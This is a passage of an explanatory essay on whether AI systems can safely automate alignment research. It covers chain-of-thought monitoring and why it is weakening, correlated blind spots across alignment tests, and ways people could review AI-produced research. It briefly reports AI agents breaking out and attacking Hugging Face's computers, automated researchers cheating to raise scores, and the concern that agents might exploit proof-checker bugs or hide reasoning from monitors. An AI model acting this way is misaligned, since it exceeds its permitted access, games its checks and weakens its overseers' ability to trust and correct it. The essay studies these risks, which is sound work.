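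Pachocki distinguishes between goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to do what someone has asked, and value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. It depends on generalisation, which is how a model applies its training to situations the training did not cover. He gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of generalisation going wrong. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people to get access, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

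He describes two main ways of training for alignment, both of which can fail. One rewards a model for following written principles. This works well on average, but it covers only the situations the trainers thought to include, and the model has to generalise to the rest. The other uses carefully chosen text to teach the model to think in an aligned way. If the developer then trains that model hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

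A theory of generalisation would let researchers predict how a model will behave in new situations. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory, and Pachocki thinks it is unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. Until then, he thinks ways of testing alignment are arguably even more important than alignment methods.

OpenAI has mainly bet on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, called its chain of thought. It aims to reward the model for its results without rewarding or punishing its reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to disguise that reasoning. If training penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model could avoid the penalty by cheating without writing down the plan. OpenAI hid the reasoning from users of its first reasoning model, partly to avoid later pressure to make it look better.

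Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it hard to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning, so there is less for a monitor to read.

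The second and third problems come directly from greater capability, so Agent N+1 will tend to be harder to monitor than Agent N even if nobody makes a mistake. Pachocki hopes that better training, combined with monitors that read a network's internal activity, can restore some of the lost ability to monitor models. OpenAI's new detectors already use internal activity and do not need the model to write anything down. Pachocki still expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

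This leaves the plan with a circular problem. Researchers may need more powerful AI to understand generalisation, but until they understand it, they have to rely on monitoring to build that AI safely, and monitoring is getting weaker. They might be able to solve this problem in small steps. A model only slightly more capable than today's might help improve the monitors enough to justify the next step, just as a roughly scraped plate can help a machinist make a flatter one. But each step has to improve monitoring more than the added capability weakens it, and nobody has published a measurement showing that it does.

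Pachocki does not want to stop altogether. He thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI, but he warns against using this to excuse recklessness. He notes that past advances in alignment, such as training on human feedback, came out of general AI research. He recommends directing automated research towards alignment and slowing down when confidence in safety falls short. He believes no lab has yet solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wants voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

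When an executive says that his own company cannot safely continue as it is, he deserves some credence, because saying so could cost the company money. His essay also helps OpenAI's case for building an automated researcher, since it presents more powerful AI as the most likely source of the missing theory.

### Whether the labour will go to alignment

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, objects that companies may put most of their AI labour into capabilities, as they already do with human labour. An AI system that can do alignment research will probably be just as useful for making models more capable, and the companies will face the same competition as before. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team supports the objection, because the company promised the team computing power in advance and, according to people close to the team, did not deliver it.

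OpenAI's September figures do not show how much work agents do on alignment. OpenAI sorted the work by stage, such as designing, building or analysing, and not by purpose, so code for an experiment on honesty falls into the same category as code for an experiment on speed. Pachocki says that OpenAI has passed up improvements in mathematics research because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent, but this does not show how the company divides its effort between those two. Some work also serves both. Human feedback, for example, made models better aligned and more useful, so any published share for alignment would depend on how OpenAI classified such work.

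The best reply to Dickens is that misaligned agents can now delay a company's next product, which was not the case in 2023. In 2026 OpenAI lost weeks of training on its most advanced models because its agents broke out, and it held back its largest planned run until it had better evidence of alignment. If misalignment keeps a company from training its next model, the company has a commercial reason to put its AI researchers to work on the problem. OpenAI took a step in this direction in August, when it gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to its new secure environments.

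That incentive works best for faults that people notice. An agent that breaks into another company's computers attracts attention, but one that subtly favours its own way of doing research may never cause a delay. A company could also do just enough alignment work to restart training and leave the harder problem of value alignment for later.

Competition weakens the incentive further. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, but Siddiqui notes that agreement may be difficult. A company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage because its rivals can catch up, and DuPont faced the same problem with CFCs before the treaty. Pachocki's mandatory standards would address this, but they would also have to specify what counts as good evidence of alignment.

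If OpenAI published the shares of its agent labour and computing power that go to alignment, outsiders could at least test Dickens's prediction. OpenAI already has a system that sorts its agents' work by stage of research, and it could sort the same records by purpose. If alignment's share fell as agents became more capable, outsiders would know while there was still time to object.

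## Can people check alignment research done by AI?

Even if a company devoted most of its AI labour to alignment, people would still have to tell the good research from the bad. They can often do this in mathematics. AI systems proved a series of long-open conjectures in the autumn of 2026, and proof-checking software confirmed many of the results, including one proof too long for anyone to read. People can test some alignment research almost as conclusively, but they have to judge much of the rest by weighing arguments.

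### Proofs that nobody has read

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, together with Mathlib, a large library of results already proved in Lean.

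On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge produced the proof with Claude and published it only as Lean code because written versions exceeded 250,000 pages. The code is about 17 million lines long.

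Volunteers certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four conditions they checked:

1. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly. Experts in number theory and Lean had vetted the statement.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent programs compared them.
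4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, went through it.

The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

The conditions come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London that appeared eight days before the proof. The post is mainly about the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, around 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers without Lean code. But Lean code may not even state a paper's main result. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, Buzzard counts around 38 such cases among 290 theorems. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem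 in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily have been misled.

The checkers can also have bugs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's users run several checkers in the hope that they don't share bugs, much as Wheeler tested a compiler with an unrelated one. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he built a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. The volunteers used it on the Riemann proof.

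Mathematicians can therefore rely on Alpöge's result without trusting Claude and before anyone fully understands the argument. If alignment research worked like this, Agent N's honesty would hardly matter, because a false result would fail the check.

But somebody first had to write down what Claude was supposed to prove. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, and experts agree on the wording. Nobody has an equivalent statement for "this system pursues what people intend and value". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values vary, conflict and change too much for anyone to write one. He also cites a result that, even when a property is precisely defined, a finite number of observations cannot generally certify that it holds across an unlimited range of situations. For sufficiently general kinds of AI system, no procedure can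 always decide whether the property holds.

Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. Similarly, no procedure can decide every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have still proved Fermat's Last Theorem. For alignment, the lack of a precise statement to prove is probably the greater obstacle.

### Judging the research or how it was made

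Carlsmith thinks people can manage without a formal proof of alignment and points out that they can judge research by examining it or by considering the process that produced it. A physicist might check the claims in a string theory textbook, while other readers rely on the authors' reputations and peer review. Most judgements combine both methods. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. A superintelligent suspect could invent one easily, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

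Reviewers usually know that a human colleague is trying to do good research. They can be less sure of this with an AI system trained to win approval, so they have to judge the research more on its merits. AI can help them through "scalable oversight", meaning methods for extending human judgement. Reviewers might break a difficult question into easier ones, or listen to two AI systems argue opposite sides. Carlsmith doubts that such methods would let untrained online workers assess new work in string theory. But the first automated researchers need only match the best human experts, and their work should be much easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

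Researchers can also study the process by testing how a model generalises. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3, though a scheming model could pass the test without being trustworthy. Inspecting the model's internal activity could provide further evidence.

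Carlsmith is more optimistic about some kinds of research than others:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | See whether the number improved | Making a model flatter users less often on a benchmark |
| Ordinary science and mathematics | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Finding out whether punishing a model for writing about cheating only hides the cheating |
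| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Identifying new threats or designing an overall safety strategy |

People have a good record of judging ordinary science. Alignment researchers also have unusually good access to what they study, since they can inspect every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed. People have a much weaker record of judging conceptual research, and philosophers still disagree about many very old questions. Carlsmith classifies research by how people can test it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

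The experimental work that Carlsmith would automate first could also help people judge the rest of alignment research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps readers find the ones they had missed. Because the experimenters would know the right answers, they could measure which methods work before using them on questions whose answers nobody knows.

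Commercial demand should also help, because companies want AI to design drugs and plan business strategy, which also requires them to judge work that has no simple score. But Carlsmith warns that they may solve the problem too late, or only with systems powerful enough to be more likely to scheme. Mistakes are also more serious in safety assessments, where one might leave nobody able to try again, than in capabilities research, where one might waste a training run.

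Experimental and conceptual research overlap more than the table suggests. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) notes that designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research, but classes it as conceptual for the purposes of automation because there is no reliable signal of progress. AI agents may become able to run large numbers of experiments before they become able to choose what to measure. Anthropic's automated researchers fit this description, since they raised scores on measures that people had designed and sometimes cheated to do it.

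Carlsmith accepts that combining all the evidence into a safety assessment is also partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic that assessing the first automated researchers will not require major conceptual advances, but he does not rule out that it might.

### Wei Dai's objection

The computer scientist Wei Dai commented that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. Capabilities ultimately have objective measures, such as a company's revenue from AI or, later, the world's production of chips and electricity. People can evaluate alignment only through their own judgement, which may be faulty. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not from deploying a misaligned one.

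Carlsmith basically agreed. Dai's objection shows only that automated alignment research may lag behind, not that it will fail. A developer could respond by slowing down. Dai expects the developers least worried about the risk to push ahead as fast as they can, and thinks laws or social pressure seem to be the only way to restrain them.

The objection is strongest for the final judgement about a powerful system. For many narrower questions, alignment researchers have objective measures, and they can run some experiments with much less computing power than capabilities researchers need. But a lot of progress on those questions could give people false confidence about the rest.

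### How honest agents could produce a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues examine how that false confidence could arise, assuming for the sake of argument that no agent is scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and on which experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about a model in real use.

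Scientists have often made such mistakes. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. The delay did little harm, but in alignment, a developer might discover a mistaken theory only after deploying a dangerous system.

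Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than human ones, largely because of how developers train the agents. If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the others. Suppose human researchers make 100 mistakes, half of them obvious and half subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 50 and miss 50. Suppose an AI agent starts out making as many mistakes of each kind, and training removes 90% of the obvious ones but none of the subtle ones. Reviewers then find only about 10 mistakes and might conclude that the agent is five times as reliable as the human researchers, but they still miss about 45.

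AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Later agents might use arguments that people cannot follow at all. The amount of research makes it harder to review results carefully and to work out which ones depend on one another. Copies of the same agent are also likely to make correlated errors, and they might pass on hidden traits, as in the experiments with number sequences.

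These are reasons to expect trouble, but they don't show how much of it there will be. AI agents also have some advantages, since they can easily repeat an experiment and keep complete records. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the mistakes current models make are relatively easy to catch. Their argument applies mainly to more capable agents doing research that people are already bad at judging.

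### Many tests with one blind spot

Correct research can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is strong. But if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of why AI agents behave as they do, all ten could fail together.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 would be aligned and 100 misaligned. Aligned models always pass the developer's tests, and each test misses 30% of misaligned models.

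If the tests are independent, 30 of the misaligned models pass the first test, 9 pass the first two and about 2.7 pass all three. A model that passes all three therefore has about a 0.3% chance of being misaligned, since 2.7 ÷ (900 + 2.7) ≈ 0.003.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 misaligned models have a fault that none of the tests can detect. Each test still misses 30 models, those 20 and 10 of the other 80. Each of the other 80 has a one-in-eight chance of passing each test, so almost none pass all three. But the 20 always pass, so the chance that a model that passes all three tests is misaligned is about 20.2 ÷ (900 + 20.2), or 2.2%.

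| Tests passed | Chance of misalignment if the tests are independent | Chance of misalignment with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 10 | less than one in a million | 2.2% |

After one test, the two situations look identical. A developer could measure each test's 30% miss rate exactly and still underestimate the risk after three tests by a factor of seven. Seven more tests of the same kind would make almost no difference. But one test of a different kind that caught only half of the misaligned models, including half of those in the blind spot, would reduce the risk from 2.2% to about 1.1%.

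The same problem affects methods for making models safe. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the techniques fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

To see which situation is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three techniques fit easily into current methods of training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and weak-to-strong supervision. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

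- AI capabilities rise very far or in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging a task turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

The two techniques that use AI feedback or supervision could also fail if AI systems collude. A developer that combined all three would have much less protection than one would expect from three techniques.

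Some other combinations look better. Debate between AI systems may expose a model that is pretending to be aligned, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns in a model's internal activity, does not depend on debaters, but a model that learned early to deceive might fool it. Dung and Mai think the pair could cover nearly all seven conditions. But every technique they considered remains vulnerable to dangerous generalisation except "Scientist AI", a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. Such systems would probably be less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use them.

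Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory. It relies on theoretical arguments to identify conditions that might make a technique fail, but it doesn't estimate how often those conditions would cause failure. It still gives researchers a reason to prefer a mediocre technique with different weaknesses to a slightly better version of one they already have.

### Two possible remedies and their difficulties

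Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get reliable work from AI agents on tasks that people judge badly. One is to train the agents on a related task that people can judge well and hope the skill carries over. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest.

The training can be no better than the existing tests. If those tests measure whether a model sounds honest, the agent may become good at predicting which models sound honest. People also cannot check directly whether the skill has carried over to a new experiment, because they would have to judge that experiment themselves, which they could not do well before. A good theory of generalisation would avoid this difficulty, but Pachocki says OpenAI does not have one.

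The other remedy is scalable oversight, in which people would divide a difficult judgement into parts they can handle, judge each part and combine the answers. But some parts still have no clear answer, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model with a deliberate fault apply to Agent N+1. Dividing the problem helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

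Combining the answers is also difficult. In the usual form of debate, a claim depends on a series of logical steps, and the judge can reject it by finding one false step. A safety assessment instead combines many probabilities that may depend on one another. In the example of the tests, a debate could correctly establish that each test misses 30% of misaligned models, but the judge could still estimate the risk at 0.3% instead of 2.2% by treating the tests as independent.

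Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, where analysts map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These maps can include only the connections that somebody has noticed. Another idea is to have agents regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check thoroughly. A separate agent would see only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. If its predictions were good, little information would have been lost. This would test how well the new studies summarised the research, but not whether the research was right.

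### Whether people can keep up

None of this makes the plan hopeless. In August, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about alignment (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky thought current human institutions could not align superintelligence, and Irving strongly disagreed. Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, is less hopeful about present methods. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and says the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves.

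Defenders of the plan can fairly point out that human research contains mistakes too. AI research should be compared with what people could do in the same time. AI is also good at finding human mistakes. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, a mathematician posted a 940-page draft of another proof, written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Human error is a good argument for using AI as a reviewer but a weaker one for replacing human reviewers, because a mixed group is less likely to share a blind spot.

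A more ambitious reply is that if Agent N+1 is only slightly more capable than Agent N, people may catch and correct its faults before they become dangerous. Developers do survive and learn from the mistakes of current models. For example, OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Smaller steps help only if halving a step reduces its risk by more than half. If ten handovers each have an independent 95% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the developer divides each step in two, there are twenty handovers, and each needs a success rate of about 97.5% just to keep the overall chance at 60%.

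Correcting failures has a clearer benefit. If people found and repaired half of the failures before the next handover, the success rate of each handover would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and the chance of completing all ten would rise to about 78%. But an agent with the same blind spot as its predecessor would be unlikely to find the predecessor's faults. If shared blind spots made all ten handovers succeed or fail together, the chance of complete success would be 95%, compared with 60% if the handovers were independent. In the other 5% of cases, every generation would be misaligned and none would expose the problem.

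Perhaps the most promising reply is that better tools can turn fuzzy tasks into ones people can check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers in Lean. Buzzard, who published the article on his blog, doubts he would have believed this in 2024. Alignment research has changed similarly, because researchers can now use capable models to test ideas about deception that they could once only argue about.

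Lean had an advantage, though, because mathematicians had already agreed on what counts as a proof. The new tools made that standard easy to apply. Alignment researchers would have to develop the standard as well as the tools, and AI systems that helped develop the standard could introduce their own blind spots.

Developers could at least measure how well people review AI research now. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide mistakes in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. If the reviewers found only 60 of 100 planted mistakes, the developer would have good reason to delay the handover. Finding 95 would be encouraging but less conclusive, because the mistakes that matter most may be ones neither team would think of.
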